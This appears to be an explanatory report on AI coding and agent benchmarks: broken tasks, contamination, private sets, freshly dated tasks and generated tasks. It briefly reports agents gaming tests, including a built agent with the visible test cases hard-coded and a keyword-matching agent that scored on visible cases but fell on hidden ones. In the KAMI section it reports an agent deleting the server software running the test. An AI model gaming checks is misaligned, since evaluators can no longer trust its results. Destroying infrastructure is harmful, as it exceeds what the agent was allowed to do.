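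OpenAI first ran an automated filter on each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. It then examined the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the project investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set). In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

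Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, just as in SWE-bench Verified. Other tasks had misleading instructions. One task asks for a function that writes out table-of-contents entries. Its examples begin with a single space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the examples exactly will fail. Some tests also checked too little and passed incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents considered it the main fault in only 4.1%.

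A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed some broken ones:

passes on broken tasks ≥ 587 − 482 = 105

If 200 tasks are broken, as the agents counted, the model passed at least 56 of them. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it passed at least 105, so at least 18% of the passes behind its 80.3% score came from tasks whose results mean little. Its success rate on the sound tasks could then have been anywhere from 70%, if it passed all 249 broken tasks, to 100%, if it passed only 105.

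None of this shows that the model cheated or remembered the answers. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so a model could pass with unfinished work. Even if the model passed all of those, about 36 of its passes would be on tasks with a different main fault, most of which make a task harder. Some of these passes could be lucky guesses, or the model may have happened to match the tests by following the project's conventions. It may also have known the original fix or found it in the project's files during the run. The total number of passes isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

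OpenAI could narrow the range by reporting scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate those scores themselves. The count of 249 may also be too low, since nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

In September 2026 Scale released a second version of the public set, with 642 tasks. According to Morph, Scale reports that the gold patch passes in every one. That check is necessary, but it wouldn't detect a test that accepts only the gold patch. The new set has only 89 fewer tasks than the old one, so unless Scale repaired many of the tasks it kept, at least 160 of the 249 that the engineers rejected are still there.

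### What each protection depends on

SWE-Bench Pro relies on licences to keep its public tasks out of training data, and it keeps the rest private. Benchmark owners have other options, but each depends on someone's cooperation.

| Protection | Who has to be trusted | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The owner, and every company whose closed model takes the test | Each test sends the tasks to the model's developer |
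| Encryption of the published files | Everyone who has the key | Someone posts a readable copy |
| Canary string | Developers, to filter for it, and anyone who copies a task, to keep it | Copies spread without the string |
| Copyleft licence | Developers, to filter code by licence | Developers or courts decide that training on such code is allowed |
| Agreement not to train on test data | The model's provider, including whoever manages its stored data | Terms change, or old logs end up in a training set |
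| Rotation of task sets | The owner, to make each new set as hard as the last | Each set begins to age when it is first used |

Licences, like canary strings, only work if developers are willing to comply. Encryption also protects against careless developers, because any encrypted files their web crawlers collect are unreadable.

There are already signs that licences did not keep SWE-Bench Pro out of training data. In its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI noted beside the public-set score that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Ganhotra reports that Anthropic's memorization checks for Opus 4.7 also flagged some of the benchmark's problems. Neither account gives the number of tasks affected. A licence also covers only the project's code, so it doesn't prevent training on a blog post that explains the fix.

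Keeping tasks secret is a stronger protection, but testing a closed model reveals parts of the tasks to its developer. An open-weight model can run on the benchmark owner's machines, so the tasks need never leave the owner's control. A closed model, like every one that Deng and colleagues tested on the commercial set, runs on its developer's servers, so everything the agent reads has to be sent there, including the task description and parts of the private code. The developer doesn't receive the tests or the gold patch, but it does receive the agent's attempts, some of which are correct solutions. An agreement not to train on test data addresses this problem, but the benchmark owner can't inspect the developer's training data to check that the developer has kept to it.

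Scores can also reveal information about a private set. A developer who tests twenty versions of an agent on the set and keeps the best one has begun to fit the agent to it, even without reading the tasks. The owner can slow this down by limiting submissions, and can eventually replace the tasks. But then the owner has to keep finding good tasks, and scores become harder to compare. For example, a score on the 642 tasks of the new public set isn't comparable with one on the original 731. Benchmarks that continually add newly dated tasks take this approach furthest.

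### Checking tasks that outsiders can't read

The main objection to private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. OpenAI found the misleading examples and unfair tests in SWE-Bench Pro because it could download the public set. Scale built the held-out set in the same way, but only Scale can check that set or the commercial one. If the same proportion of the held-out set is broken, about 290 of its 858 tasks are bad. At the same rate, about 94 of the 276 commercial tasks would be bad, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 66%. Faulty tests could therefore account for part of the gap between public and commercial scores.

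The same problem is worse for AI companies' internal benchmarks, because usually no part of them is public. Ganhotra gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 without saying what the tasks were or how it had checked them. He argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the results of manual review, the unstated details that tests require, the checks for leaks, and a separate score on any cleaner subset. A benchmark's owner could publish most of this without revealing any private tasks.

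One way to meet the objection is to publish a random sample of the private tasks. The public set of SWE-Bench Pro comes from different projects than the held-out set, so it is a fair guide to that set but not a random sample of it. It is a poor guide to the commercial set. Small samples are also imprecise. If 17 of 50 sampled tasks were broken, the rate in the whole set could plausibly be anything from about 20% to nearly 50%. A sample also doesn't show which of the remaining private tasks are broken, so nobody can use it to correct a score.

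The owner could instead show everything to an auditor who promises to keep it confidential. This would find individual faults, but having five engineers review each of the 858 held-out tasks, as they did the 286 flagged ones, would take 4,290 reviews. OpenAI had the skills and money for the job, but an AI developer would be a bad choice to audit a private set, because the auditor has to read the gold patches and the developer's own models will take the test.

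A third option is hosted runs, in which the owner runs other people's models on the private tasks and reports only the scores, as Scale does with its commercial set. The tasks and tests stay in one place, and every model faces the same conditions if the owner is careful about harnesses and limits. However, hosted runs do little to reveal mistakes. An outsider could submit an agent that changes nothing and check that it scores zero, but couldn't discover a test that rejects correct work.

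Hosted runs also require trust in the host, which may have a conflict of interest. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale's leaderboards. Readers have to rely on Scale to keep the tasks away from its part-owner, though the rankings aren't evidence of a leak. The conflict is more direct when the host develops models itself. Google keeps the benchmark Physical-Engineering's Last Exam private, so a rival can get a score on it only through Google or someone Google has given access. The rival has to trust Google to run its model fairly, and everyone else has to trust Google to keep the questions from the teams that train Gemini. An independent host would remove that conflict, but its mistakes could still go undetected.

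### Visible examples and unseen tests

Hidden tests are useful even when nothing has leaked, because they show whether an agent has solved the problem in general or only for the examples it could see. Wang, Qian and colleagues (October 2026) measured this difference in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which a coding agent, called the builder, must build or improve another agent. The builder has to create an agent from a written requirement in ten of the 25 tasks, add features to an existing agent in another ten, and try to raise a score on an established benchmark in the other five.

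In the agent-creation tasks, the builder gets the requirement and two example cases. During development, it can submit its work and receive scores and feedback on those two cases. When it finishes, the researchers freeze the result and run it on six cases the builder has never had access to. These six cases test parts of the requirement that the two examples don't cover.

Five models each attempted the ten creation tasks. In 11 of these 50 runs, the builder finished development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of these agents had the two visible cases written into its code.

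Overfitting explains only part of that difference of 80 points or more, because the hidden cases also cover more of the requirement and are probably harder. The five improvement tasks give a cleaner comparison, since their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On PinchBench, one of the five benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that looked for keywords in each task and followed prepared instructions for the categories it had already seen. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the hidden ones. Part of the difference between the average gains may be luck, because the procedure keeps whichever version did best on the visible cases, and that version tends to have been lucky.

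Adding visible cases didn't reliably raise the hidden score. Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible cases in two creation tasks, with three builds at each setting. Going from none to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points in both tasks. Going from two to four made no difference in the task of translating PDFs and lowered the average from 33.5 to 15.2 in the task of producing PowerPoint files, although averages of three builds are rough.

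A public benchmark gives developers a similar but larger opportunity. They can run its tasks repeatedly, study the failures and adjust their harness, so their score may rise faster than their agent's ability even if no task enters the training data. Scale could look for this by comparing public and held-out scores over time. AgentSWE's hidden cases won't support this comparison for long. The builders couldn't access them during these runs, but Wang and colleagues have published them on GitHub with the rest of the benchmark, where developers of later models can collect them.

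## SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live: tasks newer than the model

Benchmark owners can also keep tasks out of training data by using tasks created after training ended. Programmers report and fix bugs on GitHub every day, which gives coding benchmarks a steady supply of new tasks. Two projects automatically turn these bugs into SWE-bench-style tasks: SWE-rebench from Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, and SWE-bench-Live from Microsoft. Both published their first papers in May 2025. Earlier benchmarks built on new material include LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions with ones based on recent material, and LiveCodeBench, which collects newly published programming-contest problems.

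A model can't have trained on a bug report written after its training data was collected. Both projects also aimed to show that scores on older tasks were inflated, which is much harder because new tasks differ from old ones in more than age.

### From a bug report to a task

One SWE-rebench task began as an issue written by a user of scikit-rf, a Python package for radio engineering. The user thought two lines of the package's plotting code checked the wrong variable, so they pasted the lines into the issue with a corrected version and asked "Am I right?" Software at Nebius later found the issue and turned it into a task.

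*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches a public archive of GitHub activity, with about 10 million pull requests and 6 million issues, and matches resolved issues with the pull requests that fixed them. This gave about 450,000 candidates from permissively licensed projects written mainly in Python. The software keeps a pull request only if the developers merged it and it resolves a single issue, changes 1 to 15 files, and includes both code and tests. About 153,000 candidates passed.

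The next step is to install each project and its dependencies. People did this by hand for SWE-bench. At Nebius, a language model reads files such as the project's README and writes an installation recipe. If the installation or the tests crash, the model reads the error log and revises the recipe. Badertdinov and colleagues tried this on 18 SWE-bench tasks with three candidate recipes per task, and the model produced a working setup for 8 of the tasks.

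The software then runs the developers' tests on the old code, applies the gold patch, and runs them again. At least one test must fail the first time, and all of them must pass the second time. This shows that the environment works and that the tests detect the bug, but not that the tests would accept a different correct fix. Only 14% of the candidates passed installation and testing, which left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects.

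Most of those tasks are meant for training. For the benchmark, Badertdinov and colleagues took only issues from 2025 whose fixes changed at most three files. They also dropped any task whose tests crashed on the old code because of a missing import or attribute, to screen out faults like the one in the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified. The first version of the benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects.

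SWE-bench-Live works similarly. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) started with 8,577 popular Python projects and kept the 2,609 that were active enough and had a suitable licence. An agent called RepoLaunch installs each project by trial and error, and another agent checks the result. Old code often fails to install because the installer fetches the newest version of every dependency, so RepoLaunch limits it to versions that existed when the code was written. Zhang and colleagues also ran the tests several times and dropped tasks whose results varied. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects.

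*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends SWE-bench-Live to other programming languages and adds a language model that rejects unreliable issue descriptions. Of 1,200 Java candidates, 508 passed this check. An agent built 396 of them and found usable test commands for 372. Of the candidates, 160 had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. The extension has 1,077 tasks, with pull requests up to August 2026, and a separate set covers problems specific to Windows.

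### Automatic quality control

Nobody reads these tasks before they go into the benchmark, so faulty ones get in. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to replace the human reviewers of SWE-bench Verified with a language model trained on their ratings. On 413 tasks it had not trained on, the model's ratings of whether the issue was clear matched the reviewers' 79% of the time. Calling every issue clear would have been at least as accurate, because the reviewers had rated 329 of them clear. The model identified only 20% of the issues that reviewers had found vague and 42% of the tests they had found unfair.

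SWE-rebench publishes these ratings with each task, but the filters for the first benchmark did not use those for clarity or test quality. In one task from the wider dataset, the issue text is little more than "the new syntax doesn't work", while the hidden test checks for a particular value in an internal table. The model gave that issue the worst possible score for clarity, but the task stayed in the dataset.

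Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) tightened the process in *SWE-rebench V2*, a collection of 32,079 tasks in 20 languages intended mainly for training. They keep a task only if three models all judge the issue clear enough to work from and three test runs give the same results. This should remove many vague issues and unstable tests. A task whose tests consistently reject good solutions can still pass both checks, although V2 also attaches warnings about such tests.

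### Comparing dates

SWE-rebench compares the date of each issue with the release date of each model, and marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues older than the model. Developers don't always disclose a training cutoff, but release dates are public. The rule is cautious, because training data normally ends some time before release. For example, GPT-5.4's version label is dated 5 March 2026, so its results on issues from February 2026 count as possibly contaminated, even though OpenAI would have had only weeks to collect them and train on them.

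SWE-bench-Live's first release offered weaker protection, because most of its tasks were older than the model used by the best agent that Zhang and colleagues tested. The issues are spread fairly evenly from January 2024 to April 2025, and the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

Even a strict comparison of task and model dates can't rule out help from training data. A company can keep training a model after release and serve the new version under the old name. Dated version labels help if the company uses them honestly, and testers can avoid the problem with open-weight models by keeping a copy of the files. A new issue can also resemble an older one whose fix was in the training data. For example, two related projects may have the same bug a year apart, or a project's earlier fixes may show how its developers usually handle a certain kind of error.

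A model may also have been trained on tasks of the same kind. Li and colleagues note that the developers of the GLM-5 model used RepoLaunch itself to make training tasks.

Dates also offer no protection against search-time contamination, since the fix is already on GitHub. SWE-rebench turns off web search where it can.

### Scores on older and newer tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues ran each model five times on every task, using the same simple harness. They compared the models' scores on issues from January 2025 with those on issues from March and April. They also reported SWE-bench Verified scores for seven open models.

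| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
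| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

All seven open models did worse on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, and the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 lost the most points. Badertdinov and colleagues concluded that contamination might have inflated some of the older scores. Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap. Under the same settings, the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. They said this raised concerns about overfitting.

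Neither gap shows contamination by itself, because the new tasks may be harder. SWE-bench Verified contains only tasks that passed a human review, and GPT-4o's best score doubled when OpenAI switched from the original SWE-bench to this subset. Both sets of tasks were equally old and public, so leaks are unlikely to explain the doubling. The gaps in the two newer papers are about as large. SWE-rebench warns on its website that scores may be lower than on SWE-bench Verified because some of its tasks are badly described or can't be solved.

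SWE-bench-Live also requires larger fixes than SWE-bench Verified. Its median gold patch changes 24 lines in two files, while almost a third of Verified tasks require changing only one or two lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in a single file, but under 10% of those whose patch changed three or more files or more than 100 lines.

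Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of overfitting in two other ways. The agent solved 23.0% of tasks from eight projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of tasks from other projects, even though the eight projects are larger. Familiarity with those projects could explain the gap, but only 216 tasks came from them, so the difference could be chance. They also compared success rates by date and found little change between early 2024 and early 2025. If training on ordinary GitHub issues had helped Claude much, it should have done better on the earlier ones, unless those were harder. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from training on SWE-bench Verified itself, which people have copied and discussed far more than a typical bug report.

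### Correcting for difficulty

A reference model can help to separate a leak from a change in difficulty. Suppose that a model scores 62% on an older set of tasks and 50% on a newer one. Suppose also that a reference model, whose training cutoff precedes both sets, scores 40% on the older set and 33% on the newer. The reference model can't have trained on either, so its loss of 7 points should reflect harder tasks. Subtracting it gives

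unexplained drop = (62 − 50) − (40 − 33) = 12 − 7 = 5 points

Those 5 points are the part that a leak might explain.

The calculation assumes that harder tasks would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That may well be wrong when one model is much stronger than the other. If harder tasks lower both scores by the same *proportion* instead, the tested model should have fallen from 62% to about 51%, because the reference model kept 82.5% of its score. Only about 1 point would then remain unexplained. The four scores are not enough to tell which assumption is better. Testing several reference models of different strengths would show whether stronger models lose more points or fewer.

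The 5 points also include effects other than task leakage. A model with a later cutoff may have been trained on plenty of documentation and code from a project's older versions, and less from its newer ones. It would then do worse on the newer tasks even if it had never trained on any of the older issues or fixes.

Chance can easily produce a remainder of this size. In the table above, GPT-4.1 fell by 4.4 points between January and March–April, while the December version of DeepSeek-V3, used here as the reference, rose by 2.8. That leaves 7.2 points unexplained. But OpenAI gives GPT-4.1's training cutoff as June 2024, before either set of issues. If that is accurate, a leak can't explain any of the 7.2 points.

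The small number of tasks is the likelier explanation. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 117 and 105 tasks, and with so few, a model's score can move by several points depending on which bugs people reported that month. The error margins that Badertdinov and colleagues give, about 1 point for GPT-4.1, cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks.

The correction doesn't help with the large gaps between SWE-bench Verified and the new benchmarks. The issues in SWE-bench were all public by 2023, and some are years older. A model with a training cutoff before all of them would solve too few tasks to be a useful reference.

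### The leaderboards

The leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026) gives these results for 57 tasks from February 2026, based on five runs per task:

| Model | Mean success rate | Solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 64.4% | 73.7% |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.3% | 75.4% |

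One task is worth 1.75 points here, so the order of these models means little. Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none. Some of those 17 may be difficult and others broken, but the scores don't show which are which. Of the five models, GPT-5.2 is the least likely to have trained on these tasks, because its version label is dated 11 December 2025, well before the tasks.

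Better agents than these are now available. Vals AI, a company that tests models, recorded 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. The 32-point gap between that score and Opus 4.6's is not a measure of contamination, because the models, harnesses and tasks all differ.

SWE-bench-Live has had fewer updates than its developers intended. SWE-bench-Live (2025) announced monthly additions. The benchmark grew to 1,565 Python tasks in June 2025, and tasks in other languages followed in 2026. The top score on the full first release is still the 19.25% that Zhang and colleagues published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by 18.57% for GPT-4.1 in another harness. Both models are long out of date, so those scores are weak evidence about current agents.

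AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, a news item on the May 2026 update, reports that SWE-rebench has also moved from small monthly sets of tasks to larger batches, adding 110 tasks from March to May. Larger batches make each score more precise, but the tasks are older on average by the time anyone uses them. The tasks can also soon end up in training data. In June 2026, one of the developers published 860 leaderboard tasks with everything needed to run them (Andriushchenko, 2026), so any model trained since then may have trained on them.

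Scores from different months aren't comparable. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 37.9% on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on the February ones, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5% in February. Besides changing the tasks, SWE-rebench had by February removed a limit of 80 steps per run, dropped a worked example from the instructions, and begun to supply the names of functions that some tests call. A plot of the best score each month would reflect these changes as well as any progress in the models.

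A reference model would only partly fix this. Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, rose from 43.8% to 57.4% over the same two months, a gain 7 points smaller than K2.5's. A leak would normally raise the score on the older tasks, so it can't explain K2.5's larger gain on the newer ones. The new rules or tasks may have suited K2.5 better, or the difference may be due to chance.

SWE-rebench could reduce the uncertainty by running the same few older models on every new batch, and by running them under both the old and new rules whenever the rules change. Instead, it drops older models to make room for new ones. In January 2026 it stopped testing GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose early training cutoffs would have made them useful references for all later tasks.

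## KAMI and τᶜ-Bench: tasks generated by program

SWE-rebench can add tasks only as fast as programmers report and fix suitable bugs, but a program can generate tasks whenever a tester needs them. The Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) keeps the same questions and changes the data the agent works on. TASTE, the method used to make the benchmark τᶜ-Bench, puts together new sequences of steps and writes a task around each one. With either method, a model is very unlikely to have trained on the exact tasks in its test. It may still have trained on many others from the same generator, which can teach it the procedure.

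### One question with changing data

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes the first version of KAMI, which tests agents on routine office work with files, spreadsheets and databases. KAMI uses PICARD, Roig's earlier method, which randomizes both the question and the files the agent works on.

One of KAMI's 19 question templates asks how many orders above a certain amount came from customers in a certain region. For each new instance, the program picks an amount between 10,000 and 20,000, a region, and a name for the database file. It then builds the database, with 200 to 250 invented customers, 750 to 1,000 invented orders, and two other tables that the agent doesn't need. The agent has to work out how the tables are related, query them, and save the answer in a file. The verifier runs a prepared query on the same database and compares the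 result with the agent's answer. The answer doesn't exist until the program creates the data, so no website can have published it.

Each pass through the benchmark has 30 instances of every template, or 570 tasks. Most models made eight passes, which is 4,560 runs each. Roig tested 35 configurations (some models appear several times, with different settings or hardware) in 170,527 conversations, using 5.5 billion tokens. That total includes repeats after crashes. In one case, an agent deleted the server software running the test.

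Total scores varied little from one pass to the next. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, averaged 74.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. But on the template that asks for two words at given positions in a text, it got only 9 to 14 of the 30 instances right in each pass, too few to be reliable. The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, succeeded in all 240 runs of one database template but only one of 720 runs with spreadsheets.

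### Where KAMI's ranking differs

Roig compared KAMI with several standard benchmarks, including τ²-Bench and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the agent serves simulated customers. The index combines ten benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | KAMI | τ²-Bench, telecom tasks | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025 version) | 88.2% | 33% | 45 |
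| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.8% | not listed | 20 (estimate) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.6% | 18% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.4% | 15% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.1% | 35% | 29 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning off) | 58.7% | 32% | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 16% | 17 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation between KAMI and the telecom tasks is about 0.06 for the 18 models with both scores. The correlation between KAMI and the Intelligence Index is about 0.56 for 24 models, and two of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, account for most of the disagreement. A correlation of 0.56 means the index is of some use, though Roig considers it an unreliable guide to routine office work.

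Roig was most surprised that newer Qwen models did worse than an older one. Qwen reported that the small Qwen3 4B beat Qwen2.5 72B on a test of tool use, by 65.9 to 63.4. On KAMI, Qwen3 4B scored 50.5% with reasoning on and 37.8% with it off, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 71.1%. Roig's claim that none of the original Qwen3 models did better than Qwen2.5 72B is too strong, because one of them scored 72.7% with reasoning on, and Roig tested the largest only with reasoning off.

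None of this shows that the other benchmarks had leaked. Roig blames both contamination and what he calls "agentic disconnect", meaning that standard benchmarks test something other than the work companies need. The disconnect alone could be enough, since a model can be good at database queries and bad at handling customers. A fixed public set of KAMI tasks, used alongside fresh ones for a year or two, would be a better test for leaks.

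Some of the differences may also come from KAMI's harness. When a piece of Python code ran without printing anything, the tool replied "Code executed successfully with no output". Some models took this to mean that something had gone wrong, gave up on Python and tried to count hundreds of words by eye, which always failed. On the word-finding template, the best model overall succeeded in 57.9% of runs, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout managed 80.0%. Randomizing the data does nothing about such quirks, because every instance uses the same tools. (Roig examined failures more closely in a later study of 900 traces, *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025).)

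### TASTE: choosing the steps first

People who write customer-service tasks usually start with the customer's problem and then work out which tool calls would solve it. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that tasks written this way cover only a small part of what agents have to do with their tools. For instance, the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench have only 30 different sequences of gold calls, the reference tool calls that lead to the right result. Their method, TASTE, chooses the sequence of calls first and then invents the customer.

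It chooses them with an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts the next item in a sequence from the few before it. Here it looks at the previous two tools. It keeps one table of counts from sequences that a language model has judged plausible and another from steps the language model has marked as making no sense, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. Each possible next tool then gets a weight:

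weight = (*S*⁺ / *S*⁻)^*T*

*S*⁺ is the share of times that tool came next in the plausible table, and *S*⁻ is its share in the implausible one. The program adds 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero. Suppose that, after the same two calls, a change to a reservation came next in 1 of 20 plausible cases and 9 of 20 implausible ones. Sending a travel certificate came next in 5 of 20 plausible cases and 1 of 20 implausible ones. With *T* = 1, the weights are 1.1/9.1 = 0.12 for the change and 5.1/1.1 = 4.6 for the certificate, so the program is 38 times as likely to choose the certificate. *T* starts at 3, which favours the safest choices, and falls towards 1 to allow more variety.

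The language model judges each new sequence, and the program updates its tables and tries again, 3,000 times in all. The judge accepted 6.7% of airline sequences when the program chose tools at random and 86.7% after training. Those percentages would fit a sample of only 30 sequences. They also measure how well the program learned what the judge accepts, and the judge may not always be right about which sequences are valid. For comparison, Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline sequences. It produced 56 different ones, while TASTE produced 68 of the same lengths.

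TASTE then samples 2,000 sequences of up to 15 calls and groups similar ones. Swapping one kind of flight search for another counts as a small difference, and swapping a search for a change to the database counts as a large one. The most central sequence in each group becomes the basis of a task. This gives 50 tasks for an airline, 114 for a shop and 114 for a phone company.

Next, a language model writes instructions for the simulated customer and fills in the database. In one airline task, the customer, Liam Cohen, has to move a delayed flight, add bags to another booking and ask for compensation. In the first version, he gives his booking numbers and waits for each step to finish. Another language model then makes the task harder without changing its ten gold calls. In the harder version, Cohen tells the agent to find the bookings itself, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file,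 claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50. He also has a second, similar booking that the agent could change by mistake. Generating all 278 tasks cost $725.

### Why scores fell on τᶜ-Bench

Keren and colleagues tested six models as agents, with Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5.2 playing the customer. They compared τᶜ-Bench with a corrected version of τ²-Bench. These are the results for Gemini-3-Flash as the agent:

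| Tasks | Model playing the customer | τ²-Bench (corrected) | τᶜ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Airline | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Retail | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Telecom | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The paper's abstract summarizes this as a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, which mixes two measures. The 0.28 is the pass^3 score on the airline tasks (all three runs succeed), and the matching score on the old tasks is 0.68. The other three figures are for single runs. On single runs, the scores that began at 0.82–0.94 fell to 0.44–0.61. (That range leaves out the second row of the table, where the score started lower.)

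The new tasks are much harder, so a fall this large doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini-3-Flash had memorized the old ones, which are public. The average airline task went from 2.84 gold calls to 11.36, four times as many. If every call were equally likely to go wrong, an agent that solved 82% of the short tasks would solve 0.82⁴, or 45%, of the long ones. Gemini-3-Flash solved 56%. This estimate is crude, since mistakes aren't independent and some calls are harder than others. For the retail tasks with GPT-5.2 as the customer, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the actual 55%, so length alone doesn't explain that fall.

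The awkward customers and misleading records probably explain much of the rest. Keren and colleagues tested two agents on the airline and retail tasks before and after the step that makes the tasks harder. Success rates were 36% to 55% lower on the harder versions, although the gold calls were the same. Both versions were new, so memorization can't explain the difference.

Newness alone doesn't seem to lower scores much either. Keren and colleagues also used TASTE to make tasks for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 87.5% of 24 original tasks, 86% of 50 new ones, and 56% of the new ones after hardening. Gemini-3-Flash solved 75%, 84% and 50% of the same three sets. The original and new tasks cover different things, and each agent attempted each task only once, but a model that relied on memorized tasks should have done noticeably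 worse on the new ones even before hardening.

Memorization may still have raised the τ²-Bench scores. Checking this would require testing the same agents on new customer-service tasks that are as short and friendly as the old ones. The results also don't establish which agent is better, because the ranking changed with the model playing the customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.49 and Gemini-3-Flash 0.34 when Gemini-3-Flash played the customer, but GPT-5.2 scored 0.34 and Gemini-3-Flash 0.56 when GPT-5.2 did.

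### Generators for puzzles and short programs

Generators are also common in tests where a model answers a question without acting as an agent. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems of 44 kinds, from sums to Sudoku, and tests 101 models on them. Each kind has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² of them, the chance that a given test question was among them would be under one in a thousand. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group of problems.

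That number of instances is a weaker measure of the problems' variety than it seems. Relabeling the digits of one Sudoku gives 9! = 362,880 versions, and the same reasoning solves all of them.

*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) changes the story around existing programming exercises. In one exercise, the programmer has to write a function that splits a string into words. In the rewritten version, the programmer works on a recommendation system and has to split up users' posts. The correct code is the same, so the original tests still work. The system uses 50 settings with 50 contexts each, giving 2,500 versions of an exercise. By the birthday calculation, there is about an even chance that two of the first 60 versions share both setting and context.

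To test whether rewriting works, Chen and colleagues deliberately contaminated small models by training them on some or all of the original exercises. One measure was the chance of at least one success in three attempts. For Llama 3.2 1B, this rose from 0.22 to 0.82 on the originals but fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on rewritten exercises, with a different version for each attempt. The 3B model showed a similar pattern, rising from 0.35 to 0.88 on the originals and falling from 0.31 to 0.24 on the rewritten exercises.

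This is strong evidence that rewriting can expose memorization, because the researchers knew exactly what had leaked. The correct code for each rewritten exercise was in the training data, yet the models couldn't use it once the story had changed. A larger model, however, might recognize the exercise behind the new story. The experiment also covers only one kind of leak, training on the original exercises. A developer with access to the generator could train a model on thousands of rewritten exercises and then test it on new ones, which Chen and colleagues did not try.

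### Checking tasks that nobody has read

A generated task, like one written by a person, can be impossible or have the wrong answer. Code can rule out some of these faults. BeyondBench uses a solver to find every valid solution to puzzles such as Sudoku, discards puzzles with no solution, and accepts any valid solution when there are several.

KAMI computes its answers from the data it generates, so they are correct as long as the template is. But random choices can produce odd instances. One template asks six questions about a database, two of them about a company that the program may not have included. If the company is missing, the correct answer to both is zero. Some models treated the zero as a sign that their query was wrong and replaced the query with a worse one. Instances where the company is missing therefore test something different from the others.

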